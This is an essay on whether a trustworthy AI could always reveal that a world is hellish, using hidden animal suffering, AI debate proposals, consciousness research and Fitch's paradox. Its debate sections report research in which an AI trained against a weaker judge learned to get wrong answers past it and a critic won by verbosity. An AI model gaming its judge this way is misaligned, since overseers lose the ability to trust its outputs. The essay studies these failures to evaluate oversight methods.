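Researchers may fail to find the pain in Turchin's world just because they know too little. An AI that understood every nervous system and never misled us would not have this limitation. Armstrong argued that such an AI could always tell us at least roughly what is wrong with a hellworld:

1. A hellworld is a world that goes badly against our values.
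2. Our values are vague and changeable, and some contradict others, so we need a procedure for saying what they are. It might pick out the values that stay fixed, combine the conflicting ones into a consistent whole, or work out what we would want after much more thought.
3. Some such procedure must exist, because otherwise it would mean nothing to call a world hellish.
4. A trustworthy AI can therefore tell us that W goes against our values, roughly which value it violates, and which part of the procedure produced that value.
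5. This gives us a partial understanding of why W is bad, even if the details are beyond us.

The argument works fairly well against worlds that are subtly bad. Suppose a world looks delightful but violates a value we would form only after a century of reflection. The AI can't take us through all that reflection, but it could tell us that the problem concerns how people there depend on one another, and that the value emerged when the procedure settled a conflict between loyalty and fairness.

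We might not understand much, though. If the procedure takes a million steps, learning that the value appeared at step 412,000 doesn't help much. Different procedures may also produce different values. Armstrong answered that the AI could list the plausible ways of spelling out our values and say which of them imply that W is a hellworld.

At most, the argument rules out hellworlds that nobody can even summarise, which is less than Armstrong claimed in his post a few months later.

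### When the fact is hidden and the value is plain

In Turchin's world, the AI could truthfully tell us that we don't want anyone to be in agony, but this would be just as true in a world where every calf is comfortable.

The gap is in step 4, which assumes that the AI knows what W contains. That assumption was natural for Armstrong, who was asking whether a well-informed AI could pass on what it knew. Turchin's world raises the question of how the AI would find out what the world contains.

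Armstrong relied on the fact that our values come from us, which is a reason to think we can recognise them when somebody points them out. But a calf would feel the same pain if no human had ever lived, so nothing about human values guarantees that humans can discover it.

Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a similar claim holds for an AI's plans. If a plan would make the AI harder to correct, can a trustworthy AI always describe how? Armstrong said yes, given some definition of "correctable". We have a workable definition of suffering, but we still can't tell whether crabs suffer.

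### Evidence, testimony and ignorance

Dagon compared a summary of a world to a proof, starting from the idea that a complete description of a world can't fit inside a part of it. Any account we could hear must therefore leave nearly everything out. A proof also leaves out nearly everything, using only a few of the countless consequences of its axioms. Yet anyone who knows the rules can check that those few lead to the theorem.

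An AI that knew calves were in agony might be able to give us something similar. It could point to a circuit in the calf's brain, and show that the matching circuit in people is active only when they report agony and that silencing it ends the agony. We could repeat each measurement ourselves. This would be much stronger evidence than doctors had about newborns in 1987. It would still fall short of a proof, because we have no agreed rules for inferring a feeling from a circuit, as mathematicians have for inferring one line of a proof from another.

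The AI might instead know that calves are in agony but be unable to show us how it knows. Perhaps its theory of pain is too complicated for any human to follow, so we can only take its word. Dagon noticed this possibility too, and said that if a summary is just a trustworthy verdict, the question becomes whether a trustworthy summariser exists.

We could test the AI on people who can answer, such as surgical patients with one hand free to squeeze in reply. If it predicted thousands of their answers correctly, its claims about calves would be decent evidence. But nobody could check those claims with a calf, and a theory can be right about every creature that can answer and still be wrong about the rest. Armstrong stipulated that his AI was trustworthy. He was very sceptical that anyone would build one, and thought that whoever did would probably have solved the whole problem of making AI safe.

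The AI may also not know whether a world contains suffering. If two calves could be physically identical while only one was in agony, the AI would have no evidence to tell them apart, and the honest answer would be "I don't know". Armstrong's argument doesn't exclude this, because an AI can know our values perfectly without knowing whether a calf is suffering. It could list the theories of mind on which calves suffer, as it could list the ways of spelling out our values, and say how well each theory fits the evidence. We would then know what our uncertainty depends on, but not whether the calf was in pain.

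An AI can act sensibly on some kinds of uncertainty without resolving them. In his later post, Armstrong described a robot that has to cross a room full of unfamiliar objects. Its makers told it not to run over a baby but forgot to mention the vases. They first guess that they care about one object in twelve, then raise this to one in nine and one in six after some breakages. The robot works out from this run of underestimates that the true figure is one in three, and takes more care than they asked for.

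The robot learns this because people complain when a vase breaks. If it bought a herd of calves whose agony never showed, nobody would complain, so the robot would have no trend to extrapolate.

### Steiner on hidden hells and hidden heavens

In *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts, Charlie Steiner (2022) argued against indescribable hellworlds more generally. He imagined a world that looks fine at first, on closer inspection, after abstract thought, and even after we have built tools to examine it better, but is still bad. He didn't think such a world could exist.

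Steiner connected the idea with the open question argument in moral philosophy. Whatever standard of goodness somebody proposes, we seem able to ask whether a thing that meets it is really good. Suppose the standard is everything that humans could conclude with all their judgement, cleverness and reflection. The question then stays open only if a world could meet that standard and still be bad. Steiner took this as a reason to distrust the argument, since he saw no source of badness beyond all possible human judgement.

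He allowed that some worlds can look indescribably bad because people have conflicting standards for what counts as an explanation. But he thought that doubt about whether a world is bad limits how bad it can be. He said that a preference that can't influence our choices must be weak.

He said the same of "indescribable heavenworlds", which seem weird and awful however long we study them but are actually the best worlds. Some people worry that we might prevent such a future by judging it with our present values. Steiner replied that if a future still seems bad after long study, we have probably just made a mistake.

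One commenter found this more convincing for heavens than for hells, since an extremely clever deceiver might hide what is wrong with a hell. Another objected that nature need not make sense to us and that ethics may surprise us as physics has. Someone replied that physics can be too complicated for a human mind because it describes something outside us, whereas ethics changes as people live and think, so it makes no sense to call the true ethics too complicated for any human. The objector answered that chess can be intractable without any hostile reality behind it. That is a good reply, because people invented chess and still can't work out all its consequences.

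A further objection involves two populations that differ in one gene with a tiny effect on the brain. One population thinks that the people we imagine when we rehearse a conversation matter morally, and the other doesn't. Each would regard the other's heaven as a hell. This shows that small differences between minds might reverse a moral verdict, but not that the badness would be inexplicable, because each population could say exactly what it objected to.

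Whatever we think of ethics, the pain in Turchin's world is like physics in that it exists whether or not anyone understands it. Steiner's point about doubt therefore doesn't carry over, because a calf in agony suffers just as much when we doubt that it does. We might also want to spare the calf as much as we want anything, and still not act because we don't know which choice would help.

### Defeaters and debate

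Abram Demski calls an explanation of why an option is bad a "defeater". In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he noted that we can't get defeaters simply by training an AI to argue against proposals, because it might learn to produce clever arguments against anything. He therefore made a second assumption, that every bad argument also has a defeater. Two AIs could then expose each other's mistakes in front of a human judge.

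In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat where pets aren't allowed, and recommends doughnuts for everyone at work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second concedes.

An AI gains one point when its objection seems decisive to the judge, and loses two if its opponent then seems to defeat that objection. If the opponent does so with probability *r*, and we ignore later rounds, an objection is worth on average:

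> 1 − 2r

Conceding is worth 0, so objecting is better only when *r* is below one half. If the opponent can usually expose a lie and rarely make a true objection look false, both AIs do best by being honest.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described the worst case, in which every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing reply. Nothing in the game would then separate honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule could make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski largely accepted this. He suspected that a clever enough opponent could find a reply to any claim, but hoped that true claims would be much harder to answer.

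Suppose the second AI objects to the kitten because it may be in undetectable agony. No vet could refute this, but the first AI can reply that the mice in the wheat fields that supply the doughnut shop may be in undetectable agony too, and so may the kittens that nobody buys. The objection is equally true of hellworlds and ordinary worlds, so it gives us no reason to think we are in one rather than the other. A defeater has to explain why this particular option is bad, but this objection applies to every option that involves animals, including doing nothing.

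The possibility of hidden suffering can still matter when the options involve different numbers of animals. Suppose a farmer can keep 1,000 calves or grow beans, and each calf has a probability *q* of being in hidden agony. The expected number of calves in agony is 1,000*q* if the farmer keeps calves and 0 if the farmer grows beans. If *q* is one in ten, the expected number is 100, and the objection is serious. If *q* is one in a billion, the expected number is one-millionth. If both options involved 1,000 calves in the same conditions, *q* would make no difference to the choice.

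So "there may be undetectable agony here" is a defeater only if the AI also gives us some reason to think *q* is large and the option affects how many animals are at risk. An AI with evidence about calves' nervous systems could give us such a reason, unless the agony makes no physical difference.

### What a judge can check

The researcher Adam Shimi, commenting on another of Demski's posts, suggested that worlds might be indescribable because we can't work out all the consequences of our values. Computer scientists classify such difficulties. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short justification that a computer can check quickly. For example, a computer can easily check that a route through a hundred cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, even though finding such a route may be hard. The class PSPACE covers every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable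 amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much more.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed AI debate and showed that a judge with limited time could in principle decide any PSPACE problem by listening to two AIs that argue as well as possible. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge needs to read. One AI writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with about a million simple steps, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits, 20 to locate the disputed step and three to check it.

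Shimi thought the description we want of a hellworld would be a short proof or a short exchange of this sort. He also saw a possible role for logical induction, a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved or refuted. A reasoner who met the standard should eventually find the proof. But the standard sets no deadline for finding it, and Shimi admitted that the hellworld might arrive first.

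Demski agreed with the comparison and said it made him pessimistic. He thought it quite possible that people with enough time for philosophical reflection could point to morally important features of a world that lie outside PSPACE. Shimi asked why logical induction couldn't find these. Demski answered that logical induction is stronger than PSPACE, and that debate is an attempt to manage with less. His pessimism is therefore mainly about debate.

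In Turchin's world, getting from "calves are in agony" to "this is bad" takes hardly any reasoning. The long calculation, if there is one, goes from the calf's nerve signals to its agony. Debate between AIs might help us check that calculation. If one AI claimed that a simulation of the calf's brain had produced the pattern seen in people in agony, and another disputed step 700,000 of the simulation, a person could check that step. We would not have to take the AI's word for the calculation, but we would still need a reason to think the pattern means agony in a calf.

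This kind of checking also has a limit. In the model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the right answer depends entirely on a string of bits, any of which the judge may inspect, so two worlds with the same string must receive the same verdict. Suppose the string records every physical fact about a world. If agony could exist without making any physical difference, even a perfect debate would give the same answer for a hellworld and a physically identical world without the agony.

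Another formal account, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The aim is to solve hard problems while consulting the oracle only a few times. This model is sensible for questions about what humans value, because human judgement is arguably what makes those answers right, but less sensible for questions such as whether newborns can feel pain during surgery. In 1980, a debate that referred each disputed point to doctors could have followed all the rules and still concluded that they can't.

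### What Gödel's theorem adds

Turchin compared hidden badness to Gödel's theorem. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. If such a system is consistent and can express enough arithmetic, some truths about numbers can't be proved in it.

The theorem gives Turchin's idea some support, because it shows that a statement can be true even though a perfectly honest and tireless reasoner could never prove it within a given system. So we can't dismiss the idea just by saying that whatever is true can be demonstrated.

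But it gives us no reason to think that "calves are in agony" is such a truth, since new evidence might settle the matter. Unprovability also depends on the system, because a stronger system can prove some statements that a weaker one can't. In a loosely similar way, a better instrument might reveal suffering that present instruments can't detect.

Suffering that makes no physical difference is a poorer match for the statement Gödel constructed. Mathematicians can see that the statement is true if the formal system is consistent, so they have a reason to believe it even though the system can't prove it. We have no comparable reason to believe that a physically ordinary calf is in torment.

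### Whether debate leads judges to the truth

Demski's proposal also depends on whether real judges can tell good arguments from bad ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people. Two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. It did not rise when a single AI argued for one answer.

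That is a real improvement, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief. Among AI judges, one model improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while another fell from about 85 to 79, though the fall could have been due to chance.

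*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested stronger AIs arguing before weaker AI judges about programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of treating it as testimony. In the other two, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But if the pattern holds, debate would help least with claims a judge has no way to check, such as "this calf is in agony".

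Training creates further problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without a critic to oppose it, the AI learned to get wrong answers past the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the AI's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without one. However, the critic needed a word limit, because in early trials without one it won almost every debate by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for quality. A critic like that could persuade a judge that a world contains hidden agony as easily as it could persuade the judge that it doesn't.

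The researchers could measure all this because they knew the right answers. Nobody has such answers for hidden suffering, so if a debate convinced a judge that calves were suffering, or that they weren't, we could not check whether she was right.

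## Whether failure to demonstrate suffering shows there is none

If an honest AI examined a herd of calves and found no hidden agony, we would want to know how likely it was to find agony if there had been any. Anaesthetists who looked at a paralysed patient's still face had almost no chance of noticing that she was awake, but researchers who held her unparalysed hand and asked her to squeeze had a much better chance. The real cases differ in what hid the pain or awareness and in what revealed it.

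| Case | Could it report at the time? | Could it remember? | Bodily trace | What exposed it | Hidden from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given only curare | No | Yes | Brain activity, in principle | Complaints afterwards, and a doctor who took the drug | Behaviour |
| Patients awake under modern anaesthesia | Only with a hand the paralysing drug can't reach | Rarely | Stress response in about half of those who squeezed | A squeeze on request | Behaviour, and often brain monitors |
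| Newborns in surgery | No, though they cried if they could move | Not consciously | Stress hormones, stronger reactions to later needles | Blood tests for the stress, comparison with adult brains for the pain | Behaviour (stress), partly present instruments (felt pain) |
| Unresponsive patients | Only by imagining a task during a brain recording | Unknown | Sustained brain activity | Brain recordings, which revealed awareness but not pain | Behaviour (awareness), mostly present instruments (pain) |
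| Dying patients | Rarely | Only if they survive | Bursts of gamma waves in some | Nothing conclusive | Present instruments |
| Octopuses, crabs and bees | No | They learn from harm | Damage signals in the nerves | Learned choices and trade-offs, which suggest pain without proving it | Present instruments |
| Turchin's sufferers | No | Adults can't | Unspecified | Nothing | Possibly all physical facts |

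Whenever somebody detected one of these states, there was a physical difference, even if it was only a hand closing. Patients usually gave some kind of report too, by complaining, squeezing a hand or imagining playing tennis. Newborns and animals can't report in these ways, so researchers interpret their hormones, nerves and choices with the help of what adults say about their own pain.

Forgetting made less difference than one might expect. The curare patients remembered everything and their doctors still didn't believe them, while the surgical patients answered before they forgot.

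We can't use the table to work out how often hidden suffering comes to light, because it lists only cases that somebody discovered or suspected. A kind of suffering that nobody had thought of would be missing from it.

### How much a failed search should change our minds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a failed search. Let *p* be the probability of hidden suffering before anyone looks (the prior), and let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find the suffering if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of suffering after it has found nothing is:

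> p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If 100 of 1,000 herds of calves are in hidden agony, *p* is 10 per cent. A search with a detection probability *d* of 0.9 finds 90 of those herds and misses 10. It also finds nothing in the 900 comfortable herds, so 10 of the 910 herds where it finds nothing are in agony, or about 1.1 per cent. If *d* is 0.5, the search misses 50 herds, and the figure is 50 out of 950, or 5.3 per cent. If *d* is 0, it misses all 100, and the figure is still 10 per cent.

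The probability falls to zero only if *d* is exactly 1, which is the disputed claim that an honest account can exhibit any hellworld. Someone who thinks an honest account would exhibit nine hellworlds out of ten can't conclude from a failure that the world is not a hellworld, but she can be much less worried that it is.

We can estimate *d* for some real searches. In the 2017 study of surgical patients, 12 people squeezed a hand during anaesthesia and none of those interviewed remembered anything, so an interview's probability of detecting this kind of awareness was close to zero. Brain recordings have a higher detection probability with unresponsive patients. Among 112 people who could follow commands at the bedside, the recordings picked up a response in 43, or 38 per cent. If the chance that a patient was aware was 10 per cent before a test with that detection probability, finding no response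 would lower it only to 6.4 per cent.

Repeating a search helps less than it seems to. If two independent searches, each with a detection probability of 0.5, found no agony, they would reduce its probability from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent. But suppose there is an even chance that the method detects agony in calves nine times out of ten and an even chance that it never does. From the same starting point, the probability can't fall below 5.3 per cent however often we repeat the search, because a method that doesn't work on calves will fail every time.

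False alarms also matter. If a search raises the alarm for half of all herds, whether or not they are in agony, it detects half of the herds in agony, but its result is no evidence either way. An AI that could persuade a judge of anything would have the same problem, because it could persuade the judge that there was suffering whether or not there was any.

### What an ideal AI could add

Turchin's world is designed to make *d* zero, at least for anyone who searches by watching animals and talking to people. Because of this design, the fact that nobody has noticed anything doesn't count against his scenario, but nothing anyone has noticed supports it either.

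The detection probability of an ideal AI may be far higher than that of present science. Suppose, just for illustration, that if calves are in hidden agony, there is a 60 per cent chance that it is hidden only from behaviour, a 35 per cent chance that it is hidden from present instruments, and a 5 per cent chance that it makes no physical difference. Today's researchers might find agony that is hidden only from behaviour 80 per cent of the time and miss everything else, so their *d* would be 0.48. The AI might always find that agony, and also find agony hidden from present instruments 90 per cent of the time. Its *d* would be:

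> 0.60 + (0.35 × 0.9) = 0.915

If the probability starts at 10 per cent, a failed search by today's researchers would lower it to 5.5 per cent, and a failed search by the AI would lower it to 0.9 per cent.

The AI's failure would also shift our remaining doubt towards suffering that no search could find, and a better search would shift it further. Before the search, agony that makes no physical difference accounted for a twentieth of the probability of suffering. Afterwards, it would account for well over half of what remained.

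The figures would be worse if somebody had hidden the suffering on purpose. Armstrong said that a superintelligence might make suffering impossible to find, in which case *d* would be zero even for suffering that makes a physical difference.

### Where the prior comes from

When *d* is zero, the answer depends entirely on *p*, which no measurement can supply. People usually appeal to simplicity, which counts against Turchin's world because the extra pain occurs only in beings who can't tell anyone about it. A child would have to stop feeling it at about the age when she could describe it, and an adult would have to start again shortly before death. A law of nature that depended on the ability to speak would be strange. Perhaps some process that dampens pain develops alongside language, but then the difference would be in the brain and researchers could look for it.

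The simpler view isn't always that there is no suffering. In 1980, the simpler view was that a scalpel hurts a baby as it hurts an adult, since babies and adults have much the same nerves. Doctors who denied this had to make an exception for newborns.

Past mistakes also affect how likely we should think suffering is before we test for it. Doctors missed awareness or pain in patients under curare and in some of those they called vegetative, and many probably missed it in newborns. In the six-centre study of unresponsive patients, brain recordings showed that a quarter followed commands. A doctor can reasonably use that figure as a first estimate of the chance that the next such patient is aware, though the true figure is probably higher because the tests miss some aware patients. But physical evidence revealed all these mistakes, so they don't make it any more likely that some suffering leaves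 no physical evidence.

Earlier in the thread, Turchin argued that if extreme suffering were the dominant kind of experience in the universe, we would already be experiencing it. Suppose that 99 of every 100 conscious beings are in agony. Someone picked at random would then have only a 1 in 100 chance of being comfortable, so the fact that you are fairly comfortable is evidence against the supposition.

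This argument would count against Turchin's own later scenario if most animals are in agony most of the time. But it works only if you may treat yourself as a random pick from all conscious beings, including calves, which don't wonder whether their experience is typical. If you are a random pick from the beings who can wonder about this, you should expect to be comfortable in Turchin's world as well as in ours, so your comfort doesn't help you tell which world you are in. There is no agreed rule for choosing between the two groups.

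### Undetectable bliss

Every argument from "we can't rule it out" can also be made for the opposite conclusion. For example, all cattle might feel bliss far beyond anything people know, even when they limp from lameness or bellow because somebody has taken their young. If that bliss makes no physical difference, no search could find it, and everything we observe fits it as well as it fits undetectable agony.

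Suppose that each calf has a probability *q* of being in hidden agony and a probability *r* of being in hidden bliss, and that the bliss is as good as the agony is bad. If *s* is the size of each, the expected value of the hidden feelings in 1,000 calves is:

> 1,000 × s × (r − q)

If *q* and *r* are equal, this is zero. A farmer who would give up cattle because of undetectable agony would then have an equally good reason to breed more. Someone who thinks agony matters more than equally intense bliss won't accept that the two cancel. If agony counts double, the total is −1,000 × *s* × *q*, so the size of *q* matters again, but nobody has a way to estimate it.

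The opposite possibility, bliss, is much less plausible when there is physical evidence of suffering. Nobody in 1987 could sensibly have said that a baby having surgery without an anaesthetic was as likely to be in bliss as in pain. We interpret newborns' stress hormones and grimaces through people who can tell us what they feel, and those people describe such surgery as painful. So the possibility of undetectable bliss is a good answer to worries about undetectable agony, but a poor answer to worries about newborns or crabs.

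### Experience without a report

For beings that can't report, *d* can rise above zero only if something other than a report can be evidence of experience. Ned Block (2007) argues that it can in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. People with locked-in syndrome are paralysed except, usually, for their eyes, and some lose even that movement. People with the worst form of aphasia can't produce or understand language, but they can see, feel pain, and make clear what they want, much as a small child does. Neither condition is especially rare, so Block has no doubt that some people have had both. Those people could report nothing, but there is no reason to think that their experiences vanished.

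Block therefore thinks the important question is whether someone could have an experience without what he calls cognitive access to it, which is roughly its availability to thought, memory and decision. This is hard to investigate because researchers learn which brain activity goes with experience by studying people who report what they experience. The brain processes that give these people access are always at work too, and may or may not be part of the experience.

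A patient known as G.K. illustrates the problem. Because of a brain injury, he doesn't notice an object on his left if there is another on his right. When researchers showed him a face on his left with another object on his right, he said he saw no face, but the part of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. He may have seen the face without knowing it, or that activity may not be enough for seeing a face. Both explanations predict that he will deny seeing one.

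Block proposes looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence, of which reports are only a part. He compares this to measuring the moon's diameter. Every measurement contains errors, which we can discover only by taking more measurements. Astronomers deal with this apparent circularity by modeling what causes the errors, then testing and improving the models until their predictions fit. We also believe in water too far away for anyone to observe, because we are confident that water can exist unobserved. The best theory may imply the same about experience.

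His main evidence comes from an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960:

1. A person sees three rows of four letters and numbers for a twentieth of a second.
2. She says that she saw all or nearly all of them, but can name only about four.
3. In another version, a tone sounds just after they disappear. A high tone means that she should name the top row, a middling tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row.
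4. She can name all or nearly all of whichever row the tone picks out.

She didn't know in advance which row she would need, so her brain must have held information about all three. Block concludes that she consciously saw all the letters, and that the limit of about four applies to the memory she uses to report them. He calls this "overflow", because people experience more than they can access at once.

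### The perfect experiment

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett (2011), in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, reply that theories which separate experience from everything the mind does with it lie outside science. In the "perfect experiment" they describe, surgeons disconnect the colour areas of a patient's brain from the areas for attention, memory, emotion and speech, without changing the activity inside the colour areas. When the patient looks at a red apple, he recognises it as an apple but says that it has no colour. Red used to agitate him but no longer does.

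On the theories Cohen and Dennett criticise, this man is still experiencing red but can't access the experience. They ask what could show such a theory to be false if his sincere denial doesn't. They also explain Sperling's result without overflow. On their account, the brain stores the letters unconsciously for a moment, and the tone brings one row into consciousness. Until then, the person has only an impression that there are more letters. In a later version, researchers secretly replaced some letters with made-up symbols, and people still said they had seen only letters. People seem to overestimate how much they see.

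Block replies in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), where he argues that his opponents must assume a peculiar kind of generic experience, in which a person would see letters but no letter in particular. According to *The Overflow Cup Runneth Over*, a blog post by one of his critics, he has also said repeatedly that his argument doesn't depend on inaccessible experiences. Each of Sperling's letters was accessible, even though the person didn't access them all, because she could have named any letter if the tone had picked out its row. And if we judge a theory by how well it explains everything we know about the mind and brain, one patient's denial needn't settle the matter either way.

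A critic can still challenge Block on what it means for an experience to belong to someone. There is something it is like *for the person* to be in pain, and *Cognitive Access* (2011) argues that this implies some kind of access, which no account of non-cognitive access has yet explained. Block suggests that the required awareness may come automatically with the experience, just as anyone who smiles thereby smiles a smile.

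The two sides disagree less about hidden suffering than this suggests. Cohen and Dennett accept that a patient who can't even move her eyes is fully conscious, because she can still pay attention, remember things and form a wish to act. They also count emotional reactions as functions. So their objection applies to agony that has no effect on anything else in the sufferer's mind. It doesn't apply to a surgical patient who can't move, and it needn't apply to a calf whose pain distracts it or makes it want to get away.

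We can adapt the perfect experiment to pain by supposing that the regions that process pain are active but cut off from everything else, so that the patient is relaxed, does not attend to the scalpel and has no wish for the operation to stop. A theory on which she is nevertheless in agony would need very strong independent support. Sperling's experiment does not provide it, because it concerns letters that people glimpse for a moment, whereas severe pain readily captures attention.

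### Whether the dispute can be settled

Phillips (2018), in *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness*, thinks Cohen and Dennett show at most that experience without any function is unscientific. Experience without cognitive access could still have a function, since a state could affect someone's emotions, or be only indirectly available to thought, without being ready for use in reasoning and speech.

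But Phillips doesn't think Block has won. He argues that Block's opponents can resist any experiment like Sperling's by accepting what it shows about the information in the brain and denying that all of it was conscious. Block's defenders can resist opposing experiments just as well. In one study, a cue that came up to 400 milliseconds after a faint image made people more likely to say they had seen it. The researchers concluded that the cue had made the image conscious after the fact. Block's defenders can answer that the image was conscious all along and that the cue only kept it from being forgotten.

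Researchers have tried to avoid relying on reports. When each eye is shown a different picture, a person sees first one and then the other, and her eye movements and pupil size reveal which one she is seeing. One team found extra activity at the front of the brain during these switches only when people had to report them. This might suggest that the frontal areas, which many researchers associate with access, aren't needed for experience. Phillips objects that the team first subtracted the activity that occurred when the picture on the screen actually changed. The subtraction would remove any frontal activity that accompanies every conscious picture, even if experience depended on it.

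He is also sceptical about treating consciousness as a natural kind, which some researchers on animal sentience hope to do. Suppose they collect many signs of consciousness and find that these fall into two clusters, each with its own mechanism. We couldn't tell from the clusters whether one mechanism was experience and the other access, or whether one was an unconscious stage of processing and the other was experience and access together.

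In 2012, Block bet that researchers would settle within ten years whether consciousness requires access. Six years later, Phillips saw no consensus and concluded that "we do not know how to find out", though he allowed that better methods might change this. In *Psychology, Neuroscience, and the Consciousness Dilemma*, Balog argues more pessimistically that scientific evidence can't settle the question.

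This uncertainty affects *d* even for an ideal AI. It could describe everything a calf's brain does with a damage signal, and we might still disagree about whether the calf felt it. But we disagree less about whether a calf feels pain when it guards its wound and learns to avoid the place where it was hurt than about whether G.K. experienced the unnoticed face.

### Claims that no evidence could bear on

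Verificationists would deal with the last 5 per cent in the example of the ideal AI more abruptly, because they hold that a statement is meaningful only if it can be verified. On this view, if no evidence could ever distinguish a calf in torment from a comfortable one, "the calf is in torment" describes no further fact, and there is nothing for the AI to miss. Realists hold that a statement's truth doesn't depend on whether anyone could find it out, so the calf may be in torment even if nobody could ever have a reason to think so.

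Few philosophers are still verificationists about physical quantities. The moon's mass doesn't depend on how we measure it. Block points out that verificationism remains much more tempting for consciousness, and he cites some of Dennett's earlier work as an example. One reason may be that an experience even its owner couldn't detect sounds like a contradiction.

That reason doesn't help a verificationist with Turchin's calf, because the calf is supposed to feel the torment. If feeling a pain verifies that the pain exists, the calf has verified the statement, which is then meaningful even by verificationist standards. To dismiss the statement, a verificationist would have to say that only verification by others counts, but it is hard to see why a pain would need to be verified by others in order to exist.

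In their paper, Cohen and Dennett say that a certain kind of theory is outside science. This is a weaker claim than verificationism, because a statement can be outside science and still be true or false.

### Fitch's paradox

A milder view than verificationism is that every truth could be known by somebody at some time. If this were right, somebody could know of any hellworld that it was one. The logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof in 1963 that challenges this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee had sent him the argument in 1945 and was identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church.

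The proof works with any truth that nobody ever knows. Suppose a certain calf was in pain at noon one day in 1600, and assume for now that feeling a pain isn't the same as knowing a fact about it.

1. The calf was in pain, and nobody ever knows that it was.
2. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know the whole of that statement.
3. Anyone who knew the whole statement would know each half. She would know that the calf was in pain, and she would know that nobody ever knows this.
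4. Only truths can be known, so it would be true that nobody ever knows the calf was in pain.
5. But she knows it. That is a contradiction, so nobody could know the whole statement.
6. Therefore, if there is any truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody could know.

If *K* means "somebody at some time knows that", the unknowable truth is *p* ∧ ¬*Kp*. Anyone who holds that all truths are knowable must conclude that all truths are in fact known, which is absurd.

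Fitch's topic was close to Armstrong's, though he was not writing about hidden pain. He was defending a theory that, roughly, something is valuable to a person if knowing some truth would make her want it. Unknowable truths cause problems for such a theory, so he limited it to truths that somebody could know.

The proof removes one argument for the claim that every hellworld can be shown to be one. We can't derive the claim from the principle that all truths are knowable, because that principle is false unless all truths are known. But the proof doesn't refute the claim, because although nobody can know the combined statement "W is a hellworld and nobody ever knows it", "W is a hellworld" may still be knowable. If an AI showed us the agony in W, the first half of the combined statement would still be true, and only the second half would become false.

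Some philosophers have tried to rescue the general principle, and three of their attempts bear directly on hellworlds. Dorothy Edgington proposed that what is true in our situation need only be knowable from some possible situation, not necessarily ours. Turchin's imaginary observer, who can feel what every being feels, would have this kind of knowledge. The observer could know, without contradiction, that our calves are in agony and that nobody here ever finds out. Timothy Williamson objected that it is unclear how someone in a merely possible situation could have thoughts about our world in particular. The observer would also not show us any suffering if it never spoke to us.

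Another rescue gives up part of ordinary logic. In intuitionistic logic, showing that a statement can't be false isn't enough to show that it is true, and Fitch's proof no longer leads to the conclusion that every truth is known. But it still leads to this:

> ¬Kp → ¬p

The reassuring inference in its purest form, that *p* is false if nobody ever knows that *p*, looks plainly wrong for ordinary facts. Nobody will ever know whether the calf of 1600 was in pain, but that is no reason to think it wasn't.

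To solve this, Neil Tennant claims only that a truth is knowable if knowing it wouldn't involve a contradiction. Knowing that W is a hellworld involves no contradiction, so on Tennant's principle, if W is a hellworld, somebody could know it. A realist will ask why we should believe even this restricted principle, since some facts, such as those about undetectable agony, might be unknowable because of what they are about. The principle also doesn't guarantee that an honest account could show the suffering, because the one who could know might be the sufferer, such as a calf that knows it is in agony but can't show us.
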